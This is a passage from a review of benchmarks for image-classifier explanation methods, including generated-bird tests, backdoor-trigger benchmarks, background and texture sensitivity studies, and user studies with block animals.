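
Here t runs from 1 to 0 during generation. For colours, t_max is 0.9 and t_min is 0.2. Because of the tenth power, η falls to about 0.001 halfway between these limits. The yellow crown therefore has to form early, and each image then follows its own prompt. Bader and colleagues discard the second bird at the end.

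The result is a new picture rather than an edited photograph, so there is no matching image of the same bird with its normal blue crown. Without one, we can't measure how much the crown alone changes a classifier's output. FunnyBirds and 3DB can provide pairs of images that differ in only one feature.

### How sure the labels are

An image generator doesn't save a description of the scene, so Bader and colleagues had to check the images afterwards. They used the 33 of 200 species for which a bird classifier recognised all 20 generated samples, and 45 attributes that a model for answering questions about images (a vision-language model) could identify reliably in real photographs. For each of the 1,485 combinations of species and attribute, they generated 500 images, discarded those in which the vision-language model didn't detect the new attribute, and kept the 50 with the highest confidence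 scores. They dropped combinations with fewer than 50 images left.

Reviewers then checked 40 images per attribute to see whether the new attribute was present and whether the bird had otherwise changed too much. This left 32 attributes and 768 combinations, or about 5% of the generated images. For the 17 attributes that the tested models also use, the reviewers judged 98.9% of the labels correct. In CUB, only 57.5% of the labels for individual images match the species' attribute list.

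The filtering favours attributes that are easy for a machine to detect, so failures on them are more informative. The table gives accuracy on all concepts in CUB and on the substituted attributes in SUB.

| Model | CUB, all concepts | SUB, new attribute reported | SUB, old attribute not reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck, two parts trained separately | 96.7% | 40.8% | 51.6% |
| Concept bottleneck, trained jointly | 96.9% | 34.3% | 54.0% |
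| One network per concept | 79.4% | 0.4% | 100.0% |
| Concept embedding model | 81.3% | 45.7% | 87.2% |
| People | – | 94.0% | 96.8% |

Bader and colleagues stress that every concept model detected the new attribute less often than a coin flip would. That comparison is harsh, because a model that reports few attributes will score low in the third column and high in the fourth. The model with a separate network for each concept is an extreme case, since it almost never reported any attributes.

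The separately trained bottleneck model predicted the new attribute in 40.8% of cases and the old one, which was no longer in the image, in 48.4%. This strongly suggests that it predicts what the species normally has. The concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number, predicted the new attribute in 45.7% of cases and the old one in only 12.8%, so it was responding to the image at least to some extent.

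Part of the drop from CUB to SUB could also come from the switch from photographs to generated images. The bird classifier's perfect results on the 33 species make a large effect less likely, but that classifier is a different network from the concept models. Testing the concept models on generated birds with their normal attributes would show whether the switch contributes to the drop.

SUB has a practical advantage over FunnyBirds because researchers can use it on existing models trained on CUB. But it tests named concepts rather than attribution maps, and it doesn't label which pixels belong to the crown.

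### When the generator changes too much

Other recent tests edit existing images, which does provide matching pairs. Cohen and colleagues do this to score attribution maps. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) applies the idea to vision-language models that explain their answers in words. The test takes a visual concept from the explanation, changes it in the image, and repeats the question. If the change should affect the answer, both the answer and the explanation ought to reflect it. The scoring instructions treat every edit in a sequence as successful, so an unnoticed failure could count against the model.

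An edit can also change more than intended. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) measures how much an object matters to a description of a scene by removing the object with a generative model. The paper warns that the generative model fills the gap with what it predicts belongs there, and that it may also alter the rest of the image, possibly more so when the object is large. Either effect could make an object seem more important than it is.

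As a check, the researchers generated all the images again with a very different type of model. The main findings held, including that the vision-language models depended more than people did on an object's size and central position. This is good evidence that the results aren't specific to one generator, although two generators could share an error. Rendering the scene again without the object avoids both problems.

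*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) uses a diffusion model to produce explanations but gets its ground truth more simply. One of its test sets consists of photographs of faces with a copyright tag added at a known location.

### Triggers planted in photographs

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, plant a feature that completely changes the prediction. They add a pattern, called a trigger, to some training photographs and change those photographs' labels to a chosen class. The network then works normally on clean images but predicts the chosen class when an image contains the trigger. Security researchers call this a backdoor. When the trigger causes the prediction, an explanation should mark the trigger.

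The benchmark, BackX, also solves the problem of what to put in place of removed pixels. For each photograph x with a trigger version x̃, it takes the pixels that a method ranks highest and restores their original values:

x̂ = x̃ ⊙ (1 − S) + x ⊙ S

The mask S is 1 for the chosen pixels and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. If the method has found the trigger, the network stops predicting the chosen class. The test needs no black patches or generated content. A second score, trigger recall, is the share of the trigger that the chosen pixels cover. If 700 of a method's 1,000 highest-ranked pixels lie on a trigger of 1,000 pixels, the recall is 0.7.

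Yang and colleagues used BackX to test nine methods on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of traffic sign photographs. Gradient methods and variants of Integrated Gradients generally beat Grad-CAM and FullGrad. Grad-CAM had been among the best methods on BAM, where the pasted objects are large, but its grid is too coarse to resolve the individual pixels that BackX scores.

One finding supports the concern about black backgrounds in SMERF. Integrated Gradients and similar methods give both positive and negative values, and taking absolute values helped these methods less on datasets with darker images. Yang and colleagues attribute this to dark images being closer to the baseline, which reduces unwanted fluctuations. Brightness can therefore affect explanations of real photographs as well as artificial images.

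More visible triggers weren't easier for the methods to locate. In contrast, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues found with watermarks that attribution mainly followed whatever stood out. Yang and colleagues suggest that a network needs less fine-tuning to learn an obvious trigger, so its weights depend less precisely on the trigger.

The ground truth covers only the planted feature, not what the network relies on when it recognises a dog in a clean photograph. A trigger that overrides everything else may also be easier to explain than a combination of ears, fur and grass. And because the network has learned the backdoor, it differs from the one people would normally use.

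Even the ground truth for the trigger may be incomplete. In the main experiments, the trigger is half transparent and the photograph shows through it, so the neighbouring pixels could act as suppressor variables, as in *XAI-TRIS*. But those pixels have the same values with and without the trigger, so restoring them changes nothing, and BackX counts any attribution on them as wasted. An opaque trigger would avoid this, though it would look more pasted on.

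## Do classifiers learn to ignore irrelevant backgrounds and textures?

As Hesse and colleagues expect, classifiers learn to give nearly the same answer whatever the background if backgrounds vary independently of the label during training. But they usually stay somewhat sensitive to the background and keep information about it internally. This may help explain the low scores that Kim and colleagues found on stadium photographs.

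### Why random backgrounds lose their influence

Suppose a network sees the same object o in front of many backgrounds b, which someone chose without regard to the label. If y is the correct output and f̄(o) is the network's average output over the backgrounds, the average squared error is

(f̄(o) − y)² + Var_b f(o, b)

The variance on the right comes entirely from the background. Since the background contains no information about y, this variance only adds to the error, and training tends to reduce it. Classifiers normally use a different loss, cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. The same reasoning applies, because averaging the logits over the backgrounds never increases the cross-entropy.

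This pressure almost disappears once a classifier is confident. With two classes, the loss is

log(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

where m is the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the other class. Suppose the background raises or lowers m by 2, with equal probability. If m is 1 on average, this increases the average loss from 0.31 to 0.68. If m is 8 on average, the loss increases only from 0.0003 to 0.0013. The same sensitivity to the background now costs about 400 times less, so training does little to remove it.

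Training also doesn't remove sensitivity to the background if that sensitivity has little effect on the output for the training images. For example, a network could give two neighbouring background pixels weights of +5 and −5. If the background is a smooth sky, the two pixels have nearly the same value, so their contributions nearly cancel. A gradient map would still mark both pixels strongly.

All this assumes that the background is independent of the label and of the object's appearance. If the background predicts the label, using it lowers the loss. If it shares noise with the object, the classifier can use it as a suppressor variable to cancel that noise.

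### What remains inside the network

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, looked for irrelevant features inside trained networks. Each of their images shows one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours, and the three properties are uncorrelated. They trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to classify one of these properties. They then froze each network and tested whether a linear classifier could predict the other two properties from the network's activations. Each property had seven classes in this experiment, so random guessing would be right 14.3% of the time.

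Shape, texture and colour could all be read from the network to some extent even before training. Training it on shape made shape easier to read and made the irrelevant properties, texture and colour, harder to read than in the untrained network, though both could still be read with above-chance accuracy.

The network may not use a property that can be read from one of its layers, because later layers can cancel it before it reaches the output. But the property can still affect an explanation. In AlexNet, the irrelevant properties were easiest to read from the last convolutional layer, where Grad-CAM takes its feature maps. If one of those feature maps responds to both the object and a distractor, Grad-CAM will highlight both.

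Networks sometimes rely more on a feature that is easy to extract than on one that predicts the label more reliably. Hermann and Lampinen trained a small network on lists of binary numbers with two features, an easy one that a single linear layer can extract and a harder one that requires a nonlinear combination of inputs. The network relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label 80% of the time and the hard one matched it 90% of the time. In the same way, an image classifier could rely more on an easily recognised background than on a more reliable but more complicated feature of the object.

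In the image experiments, however, when one property completely determined the label, a second property that was partially correlated with the label stayed suppressed at roughly the same level until the correlation became very high. This suggests that a slight, accidental correlation between background and label may be harmless in a test set where the object alone determines the label and is easy to recognise.

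Later work shows that judging a feature's role by its prominence inside the network can be misleading. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a network to report two features at once. One was the value of a single input, and the other was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. The network learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for much more of the variation in its last hidden layer. In a plot of the two main directions of variation, the activations formed two clusters that depended only on the easy feature. Someone looking at this plot could wrongly conclude that the network ignored the hard feature.

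### Training on renders with random textures

Years before the dispute over explanation benchmarks, researchers who trained object detectors on rendered images needed to know whether the renders had to look realistic. In *Learning Deep Object Detectors from 3D Models*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2014) rendered free 3D models from 20 categories, such as cats and aeroplanes. They gave the objects either photographic textures or plain grey surfaces, and placed them in front of a colour photograph, a greyscale photograph or plain white. They then trained detectors on AlexNet features of the renders and tested the detectors on real photographs.

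One version of AlexNet, trained on photographs of the same 20 categories, did about as well on grey objects against white as on textured objects against photographs. It did 6 to 9 percentage points worse on grey objects against photographs, possibly because a uniform grey surface doesn't stand out well from a photograph. The realistic background was harmful only when the object was plain. The stadium images in SMERF also combine flat shapes with photographs, but SMERF's classifiers were trained and tested on the same kind of image.

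A second version of AlexNet, trained only on general ImageNet classification, benefited more from realistic textures and backgrounds. The insensitivity to them thus depended partly on the task the network was last trained on. For the FunnyBirds networks, the later training on birds may matter as much as the earlier training on ImageNet.

*What Do Deep CNNs Learn About Objects?* (2015), a short companion paper, concludes that the network trained on the 20 categories is invariant to texture, colour and background. The evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because a network can produce similar detection scores from different activations. Peng and colleagues also describe a unit in AlexNet that depended on texture. It responded to photographs of white animals on green backgrounds and to rendered sheep with a realistic texture, even without the green, but not to grey sheep on white.

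Domain randomization randomly changes the textures, lighting, backgrounds and poses in training images to make networks insensitive to irrelevant details. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026), a review, explains that the aim is to vary the training images so widely that real images fall within their range, rather than to reproduce a particular environment. The review adds that the technique works especially well when the variation is extensive.

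Training materials can have a large effect on how well a program handles unfamiliar appearances. *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025) tested robot control programs on opening doors that looked unfamiliar. Programs trained with uniformly grey objects succeeded 5–20% of the time, compared with 81–86% for those trained with all available materials and varied lighting. Removing the varied lighting from training lowered success by 15–30%. The materials imitate real surfaces, so the comparison with grey objects doesn't separate the benefit of variety from that of realism.

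Random textures are only one of several useful kinds of variation. *SynthRender and I-AsSET* (Araya-Martinez, Tom and colleagues, 2026) found that random materials, varied light intensity, coloured lighting and physically plausible object placement consistently helped in detecting industrial parts. The results also suggest that how a developer varies the images can matter more than how many images there are.

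These studies measure whether a network does its task, not whether explanations of it are correct. They support the idea that networks learn to cope with irrelevant scenery, but only the kinds covered in training. For example, a classifier trained on ten backgrounds may still react strongly to a new one.

### Backgrounds in photographs

The assumption that backgrounds are independent of labels does not hold for ordinary photographs. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, measured how this affects classifiers using ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in nine broad classes such as dog, bird and vehicle. They cut out the objects and placed them on backgrounds from other images of the same class or of a random class. The difference in accuracy between the two conditions shows how much the classifier benefits from a matching background. Both conditions involve cutting and pasting,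 so flaws in the editing affect them about equally.

The table shows the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other on only the nine classes.

| Test images | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Background from the same class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
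| Background without the object | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The benefit from a matching background was 6.0 points for the first network and 14.3 for the second. Across all the networks Xiao and colleagues tested, it was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 after training on the nine classes. They checked whether the number of classes or the number of images explained the difference and found no evidence for either. Training on ImageNet may therefore also affect the comparison of FunnyBirds with SMERF, since only the FunnyBirds networks had this training.

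To test the mechanism directly, Xiao and colleagues then trained a network on images with random backgrounds. Its accuracy on backgrounds alone was only about 15%, compared with 11% for random guessing. On objects with random backgrounds, it was 17.3 percentage points more accurate than a network trained on the original photographs. It did worse on the original photographs, where the background is a useful clue. Its attribution maps also highlighted more of the object in two example images, but they don't report a score for the maps.

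Average accuracy can hide backgrounds that are especially misleading. For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers found at least one background that made a normally trained classifier predict the background's class. This is another reason to expect worst-case scores, which SMERF uses, to fall more than averages.

More recent networks still depend on the background. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) placed objects from 918 ImageNet classes on 1,137 backgrounds from which they had removed the original object. They tested 35 models, including vision transformers and CLIP, which learns from images and their captions. Accuracy fell steadily as the new object became less similar to the removed one, and was 9 to 19 points lower for the least similar pairs than for the most similar.

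Similarity here means similarity according to other classifiers. A classifier's last layer has a list of weights uᵢ for each class i, and the distance between two classes is

1 − (uᵢ · uⱼ) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖uⱼ‖)

Bersch and colleagues rescaled this distance and averaged it over ten classifiers. When they used distances based on word meanings instead, the curves changed shape. The steady decline therefore depends on measuring similarity with image classifiers, which may not match a person's idea of an unusual scene.

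In a task with 1,000 classes, six representative models recognised the missing object from the background alone in 13.3% of cases on average. When the researchers replaced an object's natural surroundings with black, white or noise, the models' accuracy fell by about 12 to 16 points, with little difference between the three replacements.

One vision transformer misclassified some images even though its internal representations of many patches pointed to the correct object. In such a case, an attribution map that highlighted the object would show where the evidence for it was, but not what led to the wrong answer.

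### Traffic signs in likely and unlikely places

Rendered images let researchers remove the correlation between background and class while leaving everything else unchanged, which photographs don't allow. In *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) did this with realistic renders of 82 classes of German traffic sign, then applied explanation methods to the classifiers trained on them.

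They created six datasets. In three of them, each sign appears where the German traffic code makes it likely, so a wildlife warning has a natural background and a warning about children has an urban one. In the other three, the background is chosen at random from both kinds. There are 70 photographed environments of each kind, which also light the sign. Within each group of three, the datasets differ in how much the camera angle varies. The standard deviation of the sideways angle is 0 (the camera always faces the sign), 13.3 or 26.6 degrees. Each dataset has 500 training images and 600 test images per class.

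Sielemann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and two newer convolutional networks, ConvNeXt-Small and ConvNeXt-Tiny, on each dataset. They used Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP, the version of SHAP that uses LIME's regression, to explain each network's predictions on the same 16,400 test images. These images show the signs from the front in their likely surroundings. The score is the share of the positive attribution that falls on the sign, although one passage in the paper gives the total absolute attribution as the denominator instead.

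| Network and camera variation in training | Kernel SHAP, random background | Kernel SHAP, likely background | Grad-CAM, random background | Grad-CAM, likely background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small, none | 0.659 | 0.633 | 0.547 | 0.587 |
| ConvNeXt-Small, moderate | 0.654 | 0.633 | 0.627 | 0.588 |
| ConvNeXt-Small, strong | 0.644 | 0.639 | 0.561 | 0.511 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, none | 0.637 | 0.619 | 0.815 | 0.687 |
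| ConvNeXt-Tiny, moderate | 0.636 | 0.625 | 0.816 | 0.701 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, strong | 0.643 | 0.629 | 0.844 | 0.767 |
| ResNet-50, none | 0.742 | 0.731 | 0.919 | 0.904 |
| ResNet-50, moderate | 0.736 | 0.730 | 0.915 | 0.920 |
| ResNet-50, strong | 0.737 | 0.741 | 0.920 | 0.916 |

In 15 of the 18 comparisons, training with random backgrounds led to a higher share of the attribution on the sign. The effect was small with Kernel SHAP, at most 0.026, and up to 0.128 with Grad-CAM. The order was reversed in the other three comparisons, which were Grad-CAM on ConvNeXt-Small without camera variation, Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 with moderate variation, and Kernel SHAP on ResNet-50 with strong variation. Camera variation had no clear effect.

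The results of the two explanation methods differ more on the networks than on the backgrounds. In all six datasets, ConvNeXt-Small has a higher share on the sign than ConvNeXt-Tiny with Kernel SHAP and a lower share with Grad-CAM. Sielemann and colleagues write that networks with more parameters focus more on the background. For the two ConvNeXt networks, only the Grad-CAM results support this.

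The 95% confidence intervals are narrow, at most ±0.007, but they cover only variation between images. Each share comes from a single trained network, so a second training run could change some of the smaller differences. The consistent direction of the differences is better evidence for an effect than the size of any one of them.

Average accuracy stayed above 99% in every condition. After training on likely backgrounds without camera variation, ConvNeXt-Small correctly classified 99.89% of test images with likely backgrounds and 99.80% of those with random ones. After training on random backgrounds, the figures were 99.88% and 99.83%. Networks trained on likely backgrounds did better on likely backgrounds in every comparison, so they used the surroundings, but this barely helped because the sign itself was almost always enough to identify the class. This fits Hermann and Lampinen's finding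 that a feature partly correlated with the label gains little if another feature determines the label.

Even with random backgrounds in training, about a third of ConvNeXt-Small's Kernel SHAP attribution fell outside the sign. Much of this may reflect the network's use of the sign's outline, which it can only see against the background. The share of attribution on the sign was 0.738 for rectangular signs, 0.669 for circular ones and 0.624 for triangular ones. Triangles may also score lower because they cover less of the image. Using smaller superpixels lowered the shares but kept the order.

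To test the effect of shape, the researchers trained more networks on signs of a single shape, so the outline no longer helped to tell classes apart. The share on the sign rose by 0.027 to 0.080, more than the largest effect of background correlation on Kernel SHAP. But these networks also had to distinguish only 25 classes instead of 82, and the easier task could have contributed to the change.

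Sielemann and colleagues conclude that attribution to the background doesn't by itself show that a classifier is bad. Their results mean that an explanation benchmark's ground truth can be too narrow if it includes only the object, even when the scenery is random. In their study, Kernel SHAP also replaces superpixels with black, which can itself change the classifier's output, so some of the attribution outside the sign may not reflect what the classifier uses in the original image.

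### Is texture a distractor?

Texture, unlike the background, is part of the object and often helps to identify it. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture*, Geirhos and colleagues (2019) gave objects the texture of a different class, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. Convolutional networks usually classified these images by texture, while people classified them by shape. If this preference is general, adding textures to plain renders could change what a classifier relies on.

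Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) question the test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the texture covers the background as well as the object, which gives it an advantage over the shape, and that it can contain recognisable pieces of shape. They instead weakened one property at a time and measured how much of its accuracy a network kept. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% when a filter smoothed the texture. It kept 83% when they cut the image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the squares, but only 28% with a 6-by-6 grid. They conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape.

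This comparison is only fair if smoothing and shuffling destroy similar amounts of useful information. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to match the two kinds of damage. They measured image features without using any of the tested networks and calculated J, the variation between classes divided by the variation within them. The damage is then

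1 − J(altered images) / J(original images)

All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from equally damaging distortions of shape, which again suggests that they rely on texture. The result is not decisive, because the blur also weakened edges and, in a typical setting, reduced one measure of shape to 57% of its original value. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion depends on the alterations they chose and the features they used to measure the damage.

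*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) identifies another problem with the original test, which reports the ratio of texture answers to shape answers. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures therefore gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. When convolutional networks could choose from all their classes, they named the shape in only 4% of the test images and the texture in 21%. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the original test and 0.49 on clearer images that show either a shape or a texture.

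How much networks rely on texture also depends on the task. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on satellite and aerial images relied on texture much more than networks trained on everyday photographs. Because this reliance varies, we can't use it to rule plain renders in or out for every task.

In test images, the relation between texture and label matters more than classifiers' general preference for texture. If every object gets a random texture, training penalises reliance on it, just as it penalises reliance on a random background. If each type of wing in FunnyBirds always had its own feather pattern, the pattern would help to identify the species, so it wouldn't be a distractor and highlighting it would be correct.

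### Without labels, texture is hard to ignore

A classifier can discard texture because the labels show that it doesn't matter, but methods that look for objects without labels don't get this information. In *CLEVRTEX*, Karazija, Laina and Rupprecht (2021) tested ten such methods on CLEVR's plain scenes and on similar scenes with realistic materials on the objects and background. Most of the methods learn to reconstruct an image from a few components, in the hope that each will correspond to one object.

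The table gives the average overlap between the discovered and the true regions for four of the methods. A perfect result would be 100%.

| Method | Everything plain | Only objects textured | Only background textured | Everything textured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNM | 59.9% | 26.5% | 49.8% | 42.3% |
| IODINE | 45.1% | 23.8% | 39.9% | 29.2% |
| MONet | 30.7% | 38.7% | 23.7% | 19.8% |
| SPACE | 26.3% | 32.0% | 16.1% | 9.1% |

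Another method, a modified version of SPAIR, was the best on plain scenes with 66.0% but found no objects when everything had a texture. GNM and IODINE had more trouble with textured objects, while MONet and SPACE had more trouble with textured backgrounds. Some results on plain scenes varied greatly between training runs, so small differences in the table mean little.

The training objective helps to explain the failures, because reconstruction error includes every missing detail of a brick or a patch of moss, whether or not that detail helps to separate the objects. On the fully textured scenes, MONet reconstructed the images most accurately but was much worse at finding the objects than GNM, which had one of the largest reconstruction errors. Karazija and colleagues suggest that ignoring confusing details may help more than representing them.

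One method, eMORL, improved from 12.6% to 30.2% overlap on the textured scenes after its developers adapted their code to them. That is still below GNM's 42.3%. On plain scenes, the new version reached 22.0% in a single run, whereas the original averaged 50.2%.

The benchmark doesn't include a classifier trained with labels on the same images, so it is only indirect evidence that labels matter. Other training objectives may also work in their place. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested whether simple classifiers could separate objects from backgrounds using the internal activations of vision transformers. Random textures didn't impair this separation in several models, and it was possible in networks trained with and without labels. Contrastive learning is one way to train without labels. As Kim, Lee and colleagues describe it, it trains a network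 to represent an image similarly across changes such as blurring. This penalises sensitivity to those changes, much as labels do when the background varies at random.

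## What a result on simple images can and cannot show

Researchers also disagree about what can be inferred about photographs from a score on simple images. Defenders of simple images often argue that a method that fails on easy images will probably fail on harder ones, while a method that succeeds on easy images may still fail on photographs. Sixt and colleagues, for example, concede that their block animals lack some properties of photographs, but expect a method that does poorly on them to do poorly on photographs whose features overlap in a similar way. Kim and colleagues likewise expected explanation methods to perform best on their black backgrounds.

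If developers say that their method shows what a classifier relied on, even one simple image in which the method highlights the wrong box is a counterexample. But predicting from this image that the method will also fail on photographs requires assuming that simple images are easier for every method.

The table uses invented numbers to show how much depends on this premise. In it, 20 of 100 methods work on photographs, and 40 of the other 80 pass a simple test anyway. It compares a test that almost all of the 20 good methods pass with one that many of them fail because the images look artificial.

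| Good methods that pass the simple test | Share of failing methods that work on photographs | Share of passing methods that work on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 2% | 32% |
| 12 of 20 | 17% | 23% |

Before any test, a method has a 20% chance of working on photographs. In the first row, a method that fails the test almost certainly won't work on photographs, and one that passes is still more likely to fail on them than to work. In the second row, failing the test barely changes the 20% chance.

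### Are simple images easier for every method?

A plain image has fewer things for a method to highlight by mistake, but some methods depend on properties that only photographs have. For example, a counterfactual method may use a diffusion model trained on photographs. Editing a cartoon bird would require the diffusion model to produce something unlike its training images, so the method could fail even if it would work well on a photographed bird.

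Settings can cause the same problem. Integrated Gradients did better with a black baseline on FunnyBirds and with a random one on photographs, so a developer who had chosen the baseline using photographs would use the worse one on FunnyBirds. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned every method's settings on separate simple images, which makes a failure harder to attribute to the choice of images.

The size of the parts also matters. Grad-CAM and RISE produce coarse maps, and Hesse and colleagues suggest that this is partly why they missed relevant parts of the birds, which are fairly small. When they later divided photographs into 4 patches instead of 16, coarse methods related to Grad-CAM did slightly better. With 64 patches, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, close to chance. A simple render with tiny parts can therefore be a harder test than a photograph with large ones.

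The classifier can also fail on simple images. Leclerc and colleagues' network, trained on photographs, usually failed to recognise a mug on a white background. Most simple benchmarks avoid this by training the classifier on the simple images. That makes the classifier reliable, but the explanations then concern a different classifier from the one people would use on photographs.

These cases limit the asymmetry argument to failures unrelated to the images' artificial look. Photographs are unlikely to help a method that highlights an irrelevant box because it can't distinguish two equally bright boxes, but they will probably help one that fails because its image generator can't draw cartoons.

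### Testing explanations on people

Experiments with people give the best reason to keep images simple. They can test whether people learn anything from an explanation, while automatic scores can only measure whether it is correct. Schuessler and colleagues point out that people use their own knowledge when they interpret photographs. In an earlier study, some participants shown pictures of horses began reasoning about riding equipment. If such a participant correctly says that a classifier relies on the saddle, they may have guessed it from what they already knew about horses rather than learned it from the explanation.

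Two4Two, the dataset of block animals, removes this knowledge. Each animal has four blocks for its spine and four for its legs. One pair of legs always points outwards. The other pair determines the class, and is moved inwards in a "Peeky" and outwards in a "Stretchy". Participants can learn this rule in a few minutes.

Sixt and colleagues also linked other properties to the class. For a small range of leg positions, both classes are equally likely, so the legs don't identify the class. In this range, Stretchies are more often red and Peekies more often blue, so colour helps to tell them apart. The shape of the blocks is linked to the class only where the legs already identify it. Background colour and the animal's posture are independent of the class.

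A classifier trained on these images was 96.7% accurate. To find out what it relied on, Sixt and colleagues changed one property at a time and recorded how often the predicted class flipped and how far the logit moved. They also calculated R², the share of the variation in the logit that a straight-line relationship with the property explains.

| Property changed | Predictions flipped | Median change in logit | R² |
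|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.68% | 2.493 | 0.933 |
| Animal's colour | 7.08% | 0.886 | 0.751 |
| Shape of blocks | 3.92% | 0.577 | 0.307 |
| Bending | 3.64% | 0.605 | 0.000 |
| Sideways rotation | 3.48% | 0.669 | 0.001 |
| Background colour | 2.64% | 0.523 | 0.006 |

The background was a plain colour that carried no information about the class, but changing it flipped one prediction in 38. Redder backgrounds didn't consistently flip predictions towards either animal. One would expect this of a classifier that has learned not to use the background as a clue but is still somewhat sensitive to it.

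"Relevant" also needs a definition. This study counts the shape of the blocks as relevant but not bending, although changing either one flipped nearly the same share of predictions and bending moved the logit slightly more. Only R² differs clearly between them. R² could also miss some real effects. For example, if a red background made red animals harder to see and blue animals easier to see, the two effects could cancel in a straight-line fit.

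### Counterfactuals, concepts and a plain grid

Sixt and colleagues tested whether explanations help people discover these facts. They randomly assigned 240 participants to three groups of 80 and gave each group a different kind of explanation.

The simplest was a grid of 50 images in five columns, sorted by the classifier's logit. It contained no generated explanation, so participants had to spot for themselves what the images in each column had in common.

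Another group saw counterfactual images from an invertible neural network, which can turn its internal features back into an image exactly. If φ converts an image x into features z, the logit is

f(x) = w · z + b

where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Adding αw to the features changes the logit by α(w · w). For example, if w · w is 4 and the logit is 3, setting α to −1.5 lowers the logit to −3 and flips the class. The counterfactual image is then

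φ⁻¹(z + αw)

This guarantees the intended logit, but it doesn't guarantee that only relevant properties of the image change.

The last group saw "concepts", patterns in the network's internal activations that an algorithm had found. Each concept came with example images with the corresponding regions highlighted. The five concepts correlated only weakly with the classifier's output (0.21 to 0.34).

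Participants judged whether each of five properties was relevant to the classifier, so guessing would be right half the time. Sixt and colleagues excluded 48 people whose written answers suggested copying or a serious misunderstanding, which left 192. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Explanation | Participants | Overall | Legs | Colour | Background | Shape | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
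| Plain grid | 71 | 80.8% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 95.8% | 93.0% | 70.4% |
| Counterfactuals | 62 | 84.5% | 100.0% | 82.3% | 79.0% | 90.3% | 71.0% |
| Concepts | 59 | 32.2% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 18.6% | 32.2% | 32.2% |

Counterfactuals had no significant overall advantage over the grid. They helped people recognise that the legs and the colour mattered, but made them worse at judging the background. People who saw concepts did worse than they would have by guessing. Four in five of them thought the background mattered, and most thought the animal's colour didn't.

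The written answers help explain the poor result for concepts. Many participants expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently. One complained that the highlighting covered at least the whole animal in every image, so it couldn't single out the legs. Highlighting a region also can't distinguish a block's colour from its shape, since both occupy the same pixels. Photographs have this problem too, so it is a good case for the asymmetry argument. The poor result is weaker evidence against concept methods in general, because Sixt and colleagues had to adapt the method to their network and the concepts they obtained were only loosely related to the output.

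The background misled people in the counterfactual group because its colour shifted slightly as the class changed. Sixt and colleagues measured these shifts with a second network they had trained to estimate the properties from an image. In a typical series of counterfactuals, leg position changed by 0.662, block shape by 0.624, the animal's colour by 0.440 and the background by only 0.045. Of the 21 participants who mentioned a change in the background, 12 concluded that it was relevant and 9 dismissed it as too small.

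A photographic background would have made this problem difficult to diagnose, because a forest can change in many ways at once, while a small shift in one flat colour is easy to measure. It is hard to predict whether people would be misled more often, since the extra detail could hide a small change or give them more changes to notice.

Control over the images also let the researchers adjust how hard the task was. In the earlier test by Schuessler and colleagues, 83% of 30 participants noticed from a grid alone that leg position mattered, but only 43% noticed the colour. This left room for a better explanation to help. Researchers cannot adjust a pattern in existing photographs so that half of the participants find it.

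Nobody has firm beliefs about Peekies, so Two4Two can show whether an explanation conveys information to someone without expectations. In practice, however, a radiologist has strong expectations about what a tumour looks like and may reject a correct explanation that contradicts them. Studying how experts weigh an explanation against what they already believe requires images from their own field.

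### The same dispute in psychology and neuroscience

Psychologists have long argued about whether the results of artificial experiments apply to real life. *In defense of external invalidity* (Mook, 1983) argues that many experiments aim to test a theory's predictions in the laboratory, not to predict behaviour outside it. An artificial result can also be interesting because it shows that something can happen, even if it rarely does.

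This describes the better uses of simple images well. If a method identifies the features a classifier used, it should mark Box 1 when only Box 1 matters. The black image tests this directly, and the test doesn't depend on real images containing white boxes.

A result on simple images can't show how often or how badly a method fails in practice. *Unjustified generalization* explains that many experiments in social psychology prove that X can cause Y under controlled conditions, but can't show how much of Y in the real world is due to X. Its example is stereotype threat, the idea that people do worse on a test when they are reminded of a negative stereotype about their group. The more closely the studies resemble real high-stakes tests, the smaller the effect appears to be. Similarly, a method that gives the wrong object 40% of the attribution on plain images might give it 10% or 70% on photographs.

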